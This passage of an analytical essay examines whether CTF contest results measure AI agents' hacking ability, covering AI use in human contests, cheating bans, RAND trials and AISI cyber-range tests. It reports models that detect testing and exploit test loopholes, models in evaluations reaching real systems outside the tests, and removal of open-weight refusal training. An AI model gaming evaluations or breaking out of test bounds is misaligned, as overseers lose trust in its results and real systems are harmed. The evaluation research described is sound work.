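This defence works for the claim that "models available in March 2025 could do this", but not for "developer X is ahead of developer Y", partly because entrants are not spread evenly among developers. Suppose ten entrants use Claude and two use Gemini, and all 12 have the same chance of coming first. A Claude entry will win five times out of six, even though the models are equally good. At least three of the four best agents at AI vs. Humans probably ran on Claude, but we don't know how many entrants tried other models and gave up before the contest.

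Organisers could easily make placements more informative by asking each entrant to declare which models it used, how many copies it ran, what they cost and when a person intervened. They could also invite entrants to share their harnesses after the contest, then run several developers' models in each harness on the same challenges before the solutions appear online. The contest would still show the best that outsiders can do, and the reruns would show how much of that performance depended on the model.

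## Can human teams still serve as a yardstick once they use agents too?

An agent's rank among human teams shows how it compares with people only if those teams worked without AI, and by 2026 many used AI. Suppose an agent solves 15 of 20 challenges and finishes 11th, behind ten human teams. A year later it solves 15 of 20 again, but 30 more teams now run the same agent and solve one or two more challenges themselves. The agent finishes 41st, even though it performed as well as before.

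The later rank is still useful because it shows how often people can improve on an agent's work, which might matter more to an employer than unaided skill. But it isn't comparable with the earlier rank, and it no longer shows how the agent would do against people alone.

### How common agents became

Hack The Box has published the best count of teams using agents. It runs an annual contest for company security teams, called the Global Cyber Skills Benchmark since 2025. In 2026, some teams had designated accounts for their agents. According to Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*, 54 teams had at least one such account, including 17 of the top 25 and 33 of the top 100. That is 68% of the top 25 but only 21% of the next 75.

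The agent accounts submitted 4.2% of the flags and earned 4.6% of the points. AI's share was probably at least this large, because a player who got a solution from a chat window would normally have submitted the flag from a personal account. But only 46 of the 93 agent accounts were active, so some of those 17 teams may have registered an agent and barely used it. Hack The Box also warns that the pattern doesn't prove agents caused the high ranks, since the best teams may have adopted new tools first.

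Results there and at picoCTF changed over the same period. The picoCTF figures come from its organisers at CyLab Academy, who studied six years of logs.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hack The Box: median time of a solve, from the start of the event | 26.1 hours | 16.3 hours | 13.8 hours |
| Hack The Box: teams that solved everything | 2 | 3 | 15 |
| picoCTF: hard challenges solved by teams ranked 6th to 50th | 88% | 81% | 100% |
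| picoCTF: points between 1st and 50th place | 1,500 | 1,500 | 0 |

Hack The Box says it cannot isolate a cause from its data. The number and mix of challenges changed, as did the competitors, their preparation and their tools. The timing also suggests more than one cause, since about four fifths of the fall in solve time came between 2024 and 2025, while nearly all the growth in full completions came a year later. Chat assistants might have sped up work on the easier challenges first, and stronger agents might then have solved the hard ones, but a change in the mix of challenges could have produced the same figures.

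Results changed more sharply at picoCTF, where the median time before somebody solved a hard challenge fell from around 40 minutes in 2024 and 2025 to 5 minutes in 2026. One very fast team could have caused that drop by itself, but it could not have caused the 50-way tie or raised the share of all competitors solving a typical hard challenge from 5–7% to over 18%.

The logs don't record which tools people used, so CyLab Academy argues that teams used AI by ruling out other explanations. Its case against leaked flags is persuasive, because leaks usually show up as late clusters of solves among weaker teams, and these solves came early and from teams at the top of the scoreboard. Its argument that the challenges were no easier than before is weaker because it depends on the organisers' own judgement of difficulty.

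They also reject the idea that 2026 simply attracted better players, arguing that returning players had stopped improving. Of those who came back before AI tools were widely available, 84% raised their percentile, compared with 41% of those who came back after 2023. But percentiles are relative, so returning players lose ground if newcomers get stronger for any reason. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of AI use from that of more talented newcomers. AI is still the most likely explanation, mostly because the change was so sudden.

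Contests that banned AI give more direct evidence. After the 2026 qualifier held by DiceGang, a leading CTF team, many players were convinced that nobody could place well there without giving at least some challenges to a model. Several weeks later, RITSEC, a student-run contest at the Rochester Institute of Technology, prohibited using AI to solve challenges. Its organisers disqualified a little over 100 of about 800 teams, including 28 of the 36 entrants from CTFtime's world top 50. They checked only the upper part of the scoreboard, so they probably missed others.

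Most of these teams gave themselves away by submitting invented flags. A model that can't solve a challenge may make up a plausible string in the right format, and a player who submits it without reading the model's reasoning reveals that it came from a model. The organisers also wrote a few puzzles that would take a competent person 20 to 30 minutes and a model almost no time. They asked teams that solved these suspiciously fast to explain their solutions, though careful cheats could avoid being caught by either method.

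Anthropic staff seem to have run one of the disqualified teams, and members of another said they were a team from Z.ai, a Chinese AI developer. Anthropic acknowledged the complaint and promised new safeguards. A scoreboard of supposedly human teams can therefore include an AI developer's entry without the other competitors knowing.

BYUCTF, another student-run contest that banned AI, had a similar experience. One of its organisers writes in camel4.dev's *We Had to Ban 65 Teams to Get a Top 10 Leaderboard* (2026) that they banned 65 teams before they had a top ten they trusted. That isn't a count of teams that used agents, because some had opened second accounts or shared flags, most were banned because of a single member, and AI use was often hard to prove.

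### Do open scoreboards still measure skill?

*The CTF scene is dead* (2026), an essay by a player from the top-ranked team TheHackersCrew, argues that open online scoreboards no longer measure human skill cleanly. Early chatbots could solve many medium challenges from one prompt, but few hard ones. After Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, a team could write a script that started a copy of Claude on every challenge, wait an hour, and work on whatever remained. Teams that refused to do this competed at a slower pace.

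The player from Include Security who attended BSidesSF came fifth in 2025, playing alone, and estimates that the same unaided effort would have placed about 75th in 2026. This is one person's guess and gives only a rough idea of the size of the effect, but the drop would still be large even if the guess were off by many places.

The essay also calls open contests "pay-to-win", because a team that buys more computing can run more agents. This probably varies by contest. Apvrille (2026) reports in *CTFs and AI* that fewer than 30% of players surveyed at Ph0wn, a French contest she helps to organise, had a paid AI account. At the more competitive Insomni'hack, nearly every team seemed to have one.

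About 80% of the Ph0wn respondents had no objection to AI, but this doesn't rebut the essay, since people can enjoy a contest that no longer measures unaided skill. The teams' disagreement about how much AI had helped on the same challenges is more relevant. For one set, a team reported a fully automatic solution while three others said AI had been no help at all. Directing a model evidently takes some skill, and the scoreboard still reflects it. The essay counters that the scoreboard measures even this skill badly, because most of the necessary software is free or easy for an AI to write.

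Defenders of the format also point to contests that agents cannot complete. Include Security explains that with dynamic scoring at DEF CON and similar events, the problems AI cannot solve still decide the winner. The essay accepts that such problems exist but argues that they are the wrong defence of the format. The hardest finals have few places, and teams usually earn them in easier qualifiers. If agents can solve the qualifiers, the places will go to teams with good automation, and fewer people who could solve the hardest problems will reach the final.

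The essay gives no figures for this, and at least one 2026 qualifier, DEF CON's, still needed people. In one challenge, teams received photographs of paper strips printed with fragments of network traffic, supposedly carried by pigeons. According to CloudLabs UFSCar, members of the joint Brazilian team typed out the data by hand, then found that the log-in code they needed was on a missing strip. One player realised that a checksum, a number calculated from the whole message, limited what the missing code could be. The calculation also required the exact time of the message, which another player had an agent work out.

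The team finished 28th of 686. Its solution shows that this qualifier had not been automated, but also that the human and AI contributions to the result can't be separated. The essay is therefore probably too pessimistic about elite contests as of mid-2026 and right about ordinary open ones. Most people play in the ordinary contests, which also supplied most of the human baselines in 2025.

### Bans, separate boards and declarations

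Banning AI is one way to try to preserve the original comparison between people. Chess does this by keeping engines out of competitive play, as the essay notes, but a hacker needs a computer to compete. LakeCTF's *The no-LLM policy* forbids every use of generative AI, including autocomplete. The competition's organisers considered allowing only free models or only chatbots, but they wanted a rule nobody could misunderstand and expected free models to improve.

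They also say they won't enforce it, because a player with a laptop can run a model locally. Holding the final in person should help, since rivals and organisers are in the room, but the technical barriers are weak. Apvrille notes that a mobile connection gets around blocked Wi-Fi and that a room shielded from radio signals is expensive.

Eighty players in ten teams attended the 2026 final, which lasted eight hours and had roughly 20 challenges. Scores in EPFL (2026), the host university's report, ranged from 657 to 1,843 points, so the contest separated good teams, which picoCTF no longer did. With only ten selected teams, though, evaluators can tell whether an agent matches strong players but not where it would rank among thousands of ordinary ones.

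Separate scoreboards let organisers keep the larger field. NeuroGrid used them in 2025, and UMassCTF (2026) offered the same challenges in a regular division and an "Old Fashioned" one. The Old Fashioned division had no prizes, to remove the motive for cheating, and relied on players' honour. It allowed chatbots for asking questions, debugging and writing scripts, so its results were not meant as a baseline without AI. KalmarCTF let teams declare low use of language models and be ranked separately, also without prizes, and players praised the idea on CTFtime.

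Both approaches depend on which board each team chooses. If the strongest teams want prizes or world-ranking points, they will join the regular board, and an agent will look better against the human board than it should. An agents-only contest such as HalCTF avoids disguised entries by having each team package its agent as a container in advance, but it has no human scores for comparison.

Organizers can also keep everyone on one scoreboard and have entrants declare their AI use. Hack The Box does this with agent accounts. NorthSec, a Canadian contest, asked teams in 2026 to report AI use with each flag they submitted, while DEF CON's qualifier had teams declare a policy for the whole event. The Brazilian team chose "HumanLedAi", a label that covers anything from asking a chatbot one question to the mixture of human and AI work in the pigeon challenge. Reports for each flag are more useful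 because an evaluator could then compare an agent with human teams on the challenges those teams solved without AI.

Teams may not report their AI use accurately. Apvrille has noticed that players say in public that they hardly use AI, even though it is visible on screens all over the room. She attributes this more to self-deception than to lying, because people remember the part they did themselves. If she is right, declarations would undercount AI use even in a contest where nobody meant to cheat.

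### Harder challenges and finer scoring

Organisers can also accept AI and write challenges it can't solve. This preserves differences between the best teams but leaves out everyone else, since models have already solved anything a beginner could. Such challenges may not stay unsolved for long either. Debono (2026), in *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund*, complains that an author can spend months on a challenge, only for a model released the day before the contest to solve it on the first attempt. His employer, the security firm OtterSec, sponsors CTFs and has set aside $100,000 for new formats.

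Models fail some challenges for reasons that have little to do with hacking skill. Another problem in the DEF CON qualifier contained a recording from an imaginary classroom voting system. The Brazilian players analysed the radio signal correctly and looked for the student numbers such a system would need. Their agents tried a long list of decodings and failed too. The recording held no student numbers, only tones that spelled out the flag once the solver discarded most of the characters. CloudLabs UFSCar calls it a poor challenge.

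KalmarCTF and LakeCTF have instead made their scoring steeper, so that a single challenge solved by people could outweigh many that agents solve. Debono regards this as a stopgap and prefers relative scoring, where a team earns points for how well its solution performs against other teams' solutions. In June 2026 he ran a challenge based on a shooting game. Teams worked out how the game communicated with its server, then wrote cheats and bots to beat each other's players. He thinks the scoreboard reflected each team's effort well, but he doesn't know how to do the same for cryptography, web or binary exploitation. An agent's place on such a scoreboard would also depend entirely on its opponents that day, and there would be no fixed list of solved challenges to compare across contests.

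### Attack-defence contests

Attack-defence contests already score teams against one another, and the opponents can adapt. CyLab Academy repeats the argument that defending live services under pressure is harder to automate than solving fixed puzzles. In related student contests, teams only defend, and the attackers are human. One of the attackers' leaders told The Star (*AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown*, 2026) that they are expected to use custom malware the students have never seen.

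Scores did not bunch together at the DEF CON final in August 2026, an attack-defence contest. Blue Water won with 578,103 points, 27% more than the runner-up, according to Georgia Tech, some of whose students were on the team. The format can therefore still separate elite teams, but the result doesn't show that people made the difference, because Georgia Tech doesn't mention in its account how any team used AI. Debono warns that results in this format often depend on preparation, such as software that automatically copies a rival's attack, and that AI can speed up this preparation too.

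The main study of agents in this format had no human teams. Balassone and colleagues ran 23 fifteen-minute matches on Hack The Box in 2025. Both sides used CAI with Claude Sonnet 4, and each had one agent attacking and another defending. This produced 46 results, one per side per match.

| Result | Sides (of 46) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Got into the opponent's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Repaired at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
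| Repaired a flaw and kept every service available | 11 | 23.9% |
| Did both and kept the opponent out | 7 | 15.2% |

Defending agents repaired flaws significantly more often than attacking agents got in. The difference disappeared when a successful defence also had to keep services running, partly because the defending agents often broke something else, such as the remote log-in settings, while making a repair. The researchers present this as evidence against the claim that AI favours attackers.

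The lack of a significant difference in such a small sample doesn't show that attackers and defenders are equal. For the strictest definition of defence, the 95% interval runs from a 4-point advantage for defenders to a 30-point advantage for attackers. The measures of attack and defence are also hard to compare, because an attacker needed one way in and a defender had to meet three conditions.

The match results would make a poor yardstick too. Twelve of the 23 matches were draws, and in nine of those, both sides got full marks for availability and captured no flags. The paper attributes three wins to captured flags, but in two of those each side captured one flag and availability decided the result, so attacks decided only one match.

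The second team also won nine of the 11 matches that had a winner, although both teams used the same model and harness. If the teams were equal, a result at least that lopsided would occur about 6.5% of the time. The result may be due to luck or to an unnoticed difference in the set-up, which the researchers did not randomise. Either way, a few short matches could easily make one of two identical agents look better.

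People had to redirect the agents during some matches, so the study doesn't show that the format limits the effect of human help or that it rewards human skill. Two of the seven researchers work for Alias Robotics, and the paper ends by recommending CAI to defenders. CyLab Academy cites this study and another Alias Robotics paper in its case for the format, so that case is less independent than it looks. Hack The Box closed the platform in June 2025, so the study could not be repeated. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), by the group behind CAI, later covered 20-minute matches between Alias Robotics' own model and GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4, again without human teams.

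### Comparing results across years

The contests of early 2025 may be among the last large ones in which most human teams used little AI. picoCTF and Cyber Apocalypse each had thousands of active teams that spring, and no contest that enforces a ban on AI is nearly that large.

But nobody knows how much AI those teams used. Include Security recalls that almost half of the players in the room at BSidesSF in 2025 had ChatGPT open. Most participants in Hack The Box's events also used AI tools that year. The picoCTF logs are somewhat reassuring, because the solve rate on hard challenges stayed in its usual range until 2026. By then, AI had probably made the easy and medium challenges faster to solve but changed little on the hard ones. A 2025 percentile is therefore less trustworthy if it depended on solving easy challenges quickly than if it depended on solving hard ones.

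If an agent finishes in the same percentile in similar contests in 2025 and 2026, it has very likely improved, because its opponents have improved too, but the ranks don't show by how much. Running a current agent on the 2025 challenges would keep the old human scores as a fixed reference, but the solutions are now online and may be in the model's training data. Organisers of an in-person contest without AI could avoid both problems by giving an agent the same new challenges at the same time, without ranking it on the official scoreboard. With ten teams, though, each place would span ten percentage points, so the comparison would be coarse.

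## Does a good placement show an ability to attack real systems?

A good placement shows that an agent can find and exploit weaknesses in software, which attackers often need to do. It is much weaker evidence that the agent can carry out the rest of an intrusion, which includes choosing a victim, moving between machines, avoiding the people watching the network, and keeping access long enough to steal or damage something. Most contests leave out nearly all of these steps. But many real victims are easier to break into than a contest challenge, so a poor placement doesn't show that an agent is harmless.

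### What contests leave out

A CTF player knows that every challenge has a solution and so has reason to keep trying, while an intruder may spend days on a well-maintained server that has no usable flaw. The player also knows when to stop, because the scoring system accepts the flag. The flag's format can help too. In the invented vault.bin challenge, the agent worked out the password only because it knew that the secret began with "CTF{".

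A challenge also usually gives the player one program or website and a category label that hints at what to look for, while a company may have thousands of machines that are of no use to an attacker.

*Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* (2026) measures how much this kind of help matters by testing five open-source hacking agents on 50 flaws in web software. The agents exploited up to 90% of the flaws when they were told what each one was. When they had to look for themselves, they found only about half, mainly because they misread the messy output of their scanning tools. An agent that finds half the flaws and exploits 90% of those would succeed on 45%. A CTF challenge falls between the two conditions, because the player knows there is a flaw but isn't told what it is.

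The next table compares three types of contest with the parts of an intrusion.

| Part of an intrusion | Jeopardy contest | Attack-defence contest | DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | no | hardly | no |
| Finding a flaw | yes | yes | yes, including some real ones |
| Getting in | in some challenges | yes | no, a crash was enough |
| Moving through a network | rarely | rarely | no |
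| Staying unnoticed | no | sometimes | no |
| Keeping access | no | sometimes | no |
| Coping with a defender | no | yes | no |

Attack-defence contests are the closest of these competitions to attacking real systems. An entrant may need to hide an attack so that rivals can't copy it, and can lose access when the other team repairs the flaw. But the defenders know an attack is coming, and in Balassone and colleagues' 15-minute matches, each side had only one opposing machine to get into. In the student network-defence contests that Anthropic entered, Claude only defended. Its ranks there are evidence of how it copes with live opponents, but they don't show whether it could attack.

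### Nineteen models on 300 servers

Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems* that finding a flag is a poor substitute for taking over a machine. For a test without flags, they built 300 servers, each running one service with a publicly documented flaw that lets an outsider run commands. Half of the servers also ran one up-to-date service with no known flaw, and the other half ran three. The agent got the server's address and a few standard security tools, but no hint about which service was vulnerable. It succeeded if it gained working command-line access before reaching a limit of around 40 minutes or 40 steps.

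Google's Gemini 3 Pro did best of the 19 models. It broke into 69.3% of the servers with one secure service and 68.7% of those with three. The lowest rate for any model was 10.7%. Extra secure services made little difference overall, although agents sometimes wasted all their steps attacking one.

Luo and colleagues gave each model three attempts per server and counted a success if any attempt worked. If every server were equally hard, a 69.3% success rate over three attempts would mean about 33% per attempt, since 1 − 0.67³ is roughly 0.7. Servers differ in difficulty, so the real rate per attempt was probably higher, but it can't have been above 69.3%.

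The agents' goal in this test is more realistic than in most CTFs, but reaching it required little original hacking. The agents had Metasploit, a free toolkit with ready-made attacks for many known flaws, and mostly had to identify the vulnerable service, pick the right attack and configure it. Luo and colleagues attribute 46% of the failures to inadequate tools (including cases where Metasploit had no attack for the flaw) and 42% to models misusing the tools. A better toolkit would presumably have raised the scores even with the same models.

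Ready-made attacks also made up for gaps in a model's knowledge. Metasploit already had an attack for a flaw that became public three months after Gemini 3 Pro's training data ended, so the model was still able to break into servers through that flaw.

On the simpler servers, Gemini 3 Pro came first, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 came second with 68.0%, two servers out of 150 behind. Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 followed at around 50%. The developers did not finish in this order in any of the contests. At AI vs. Humans, at least three of the four best agents probably ran on Claude. In 0ca's NeuroGrid entry, Gemini 3 Pro solved no medium or hard challenges, though each model worked on a different set.

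The closest match is Wiz's laboratory test, in which slightly newer Google and Anthropic models nearly tied and GPT-5.2 did worse. The similar results from two tests are some evidence that GPT-5.2 was weaker at this kind of work. Kimi's third place is more surprising, because AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones through most of 2025.

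The 300 servers contain only 30 different flaws, each on ten servers, which also makes the order of the models less certain. If a model always got the same result on all ten, the test would in effect have only 30 questions. By Miller's formula, it would then usually detect a difference between two models only if the difference was at least about 35 percentage points. Results did vary within each group of ten, so the test can detect somewhat smaller differences, and comparing models flaw by flaw would help further. But the gap of roughly 18 points between Claude and GPT-5.2 still isn't conclusive.

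### RAND's trial and its rerun

A person with an AI assistant might succeed where the AI alone would fail, or might get in the AI's way. RAND, an American policy research institute, tested this for AISI in a randomised trial with 157 participants between September 2025 and January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that half the participants had access to AI. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

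The participants ranged from novices to people with technical backgrounds. They attempted three chains of tasks, each covering a whole attack, which involved network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting flaws. AI access produced no statistically significant increase in the number who completed a chain. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants.

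The lack of a statistically significant difference doesn't mean that AI had no effect. Even if all 157 people had attempted a chain that about half of them could finish, the same formula puts the smallest reliably detectable difference at about 22 points. Novices were only part of the sample, so a real 18-point benefit could easily have gone undetected. The novices who finished a challenge were also 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast, but those differences weren't significant either.

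AI helped novices most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues interpret this to mean that AI helped beginners get started and stay motivated, but did less to improve their ability to complete an attack.

RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code and got a very different result (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*).

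| | Trial, 2025–26 | Rerun, as of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who did the hacking | people, half of them with AI | Claude Code, lightly supervised |
| Models | o3, GPT-5, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |
| Time | up to eight hours | under an hour per challenge |
| Outcome | almost nobody completed the harder chains | all challenges solved, for under $20 in total |

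The prompts contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and the person supervising mainly dealt with frozen processes. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone able to install Claude Code could now do what even fairly technical people could not do with 2025 chatbots.

That is convincing for these challenges, but the rerun used newer models and also let them run commands themselves instead of advising a person through a chat window. We can't tell from the comparison how much each change contributed. The runs also weren't fully independent, because one model used progress that a different model had left on the target. Sperisen and colleagues count this as a finding, since a real attacker's agent could do the same on a system whose owner had not fully cleaned up after an earlier break-in.

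The two studies show why it is hard to judge from a contest placement how much of a threat an AI poses. Sonnet 3.7 is very probably the model that solved 19 of 20 challenges for Anthropic at AI vs. Humans. In the trial a few months later, people who used that model or a stronger one as a chatbot mostly failed to complete an attack. A year after the contest, newer agents completed one for a few dollars.

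But even the rerun used passive targets, with nobody watching for the intruder. Sperisen and colleagues point out that such tests also leave out the help AI gives to defenders. They want future evaluations to include people who can detect an attack and respond, though such evaluations would cost more and their results would depend on how good the defenders were.

### Why contests can understate the danger

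The harness can limit a model's performance in a contest, just as it can in a laboratory. Lin, Jones and colleagues argue in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals In Real-World Penetration Testing* that existing benchmarks seriously underestimate agents, partly for this reason. They tested agents and professional penetration testers on a live company-style network of real machines, and report that purpose-built agents can outperform 90% of the professionals. Gray Swan's *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals* credits much of this result to ARTEMIS, a harness built for the purpose. However, penetration testers usually have less reason to hide than criminals do.

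Short runs also limit what a placement can show. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on simulated attacks. Each tenfold increase in the computing power the models used added roughly the same number of completed steps, with no observed plateau. CAI's result after three hours at Cyber Apocalypse therefore doesn't show what a criminal group could achieve with the same agent in a month.

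Developers' safeguards also lower scores. Half of RAND's participants with AI access had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-ups. Refusals are a real obstacle for someone using a public chatbot, so an estimate of the danger should include them. They are less of an obstacle with open-weight models, because users can remove the refusal training, and AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of such models.

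The greatest difference may be that real attackers can choose their targets. An agent that can break into only 1% of servers would do terribly in a contest with 20 challenges, but its owner could point it at 10,000 servers and expect to get into about 100.

Events in 2026 suggest that basic skills are often enough to break into real systems. During security evaluations that summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems outside the tests. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that most got in by simple means, such as reusing exposed passwords or other credentials. As of September, observers had not yet seen a rise in attacks to match the rise in capability.

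By November, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a British government agency, had described a marked increase in attacks using AI since September, driven by freely available hacking agents and cheap models, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The agency added that none of the weaknesses these attackers exploited were new. The 300-server test, which used old flaws and public tools, resembles these attacks more closely than an elite CTF does.

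### Longer attacks and the evidence gap

In February 2026, there was still little evidence that AI could carry out a long attack alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in real cyberattacks. But according to the news site TechInformed, its chapter on the subject concluded that AI could not reliably complete long, multi-stage attacks without people. Agents ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors.

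Bengio and colleagues say governments face an "evidence dilemma", because acting early may mean adopting measures that don't work, while waiting for firm evidence may leave people exposed. They also warn that testing has become less reliable because models more often detect that they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. Contests may also be unreliable in this way. A CTF challenge is obviously a game, so a model may be more or less likely to hack there than on what looks like a real company's network.

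Long attacks are hard partly because errors accumulate. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, each with the same chance of success q, and any failure ends it. The chance of completing the attack is

P = q³²

P is 19% when q is 95%, and 72% when q is 99%. Real agents can retry, so the formula underestimates their chance of success. It still shows how an agent that solves most individual puzzles could fail at nearly every complete attack, and how a small gain in reliability could change that.

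AISI's The Last Ones is a simulated attack of this length on a network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take an expert 20 hours. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in three of ten attempts. AISI reports that by May a newer version had succeeded in six of ten. In the formula, raising the success rate from 30% to 60% requires q to rise only from 96.3% to 98.4%. The conclusion about long attacks was therefore out of date within about two months, at least for weakly defended networks.

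Models that do equally well on short tasks can differ on this range. On AISI's narrow tasks, which resemble CTF challenges, the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, but on The Last Ones it did worse than the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5. GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, matched Opus 4.6 on the narrow tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on the range. AISI considers the range results weaker evidence because it has so few ranges. Still, they give reason not to assume that two agents with similar CTF scores would be equally good at breaking into a company.

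### Where the tests stand in late 2026

Every leading model had solved all of AISI's basic tasks by February 2026, according to The Decoder. At the expert level, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% that spring and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 52.4% and 48.6%. Scores therefore differed much more between each developer's two models than between the two developers.

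Public tests have saturated even faster. A co-founder of Armadin, which sells AI-run attack tests, says its agents beat every public hacking benchmark within four weeks (Constantin, 2026, *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*). He has a product to promote, but AISI had a similar experience. It spent five months building Zero Energy, its hardest range, and expected it to last, but two OpenAI models solved it the first time AISI used it.

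| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |

These figures come from Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. Press reports of a five-hour break-in refer to GPT-6.2 Astra's single fastest run. The models had to take control of the research section of a simulated company network that followed many standard security practices. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. This is much closer to a real intrusion than anything in the 2025 contests.

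The range still had automatic protection software but no security staff to notice the intruder and respond, so the result doesn't show whether the models could stay hidden or keep their access. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users. AISI also switched off the models' safeguards, and a set-up error gave them more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the next version of the range will separately test getting in from outside and moving around inside. AISI hasn't yet published results for any other developer's models on Zero Energy, so the result doesn't show how developers rank.

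Some tests are still hard. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers a set of tasks on real software and hardware that require finding unknown flaws.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard tasks than on the medium ones, so the difficulty labels may be unreliable, or there may be too few tasks at each level for a reliable comparison. The improvement from one model to the next is clear at every difficulty level except the highest.

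Models also score lower on newer flaws. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports OpenAI's own figures, which show that the model scored 100% on a test called ExploitBench but 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The model may have learned about the older flaws in training, or the new ones may be harder. Either way, the perfect score greatly overstated how well the model could exploit new flaws. The 2025 contests avoided this error by using new challenges, but the models that played in them are several generations behind those that solved Zero Energy.
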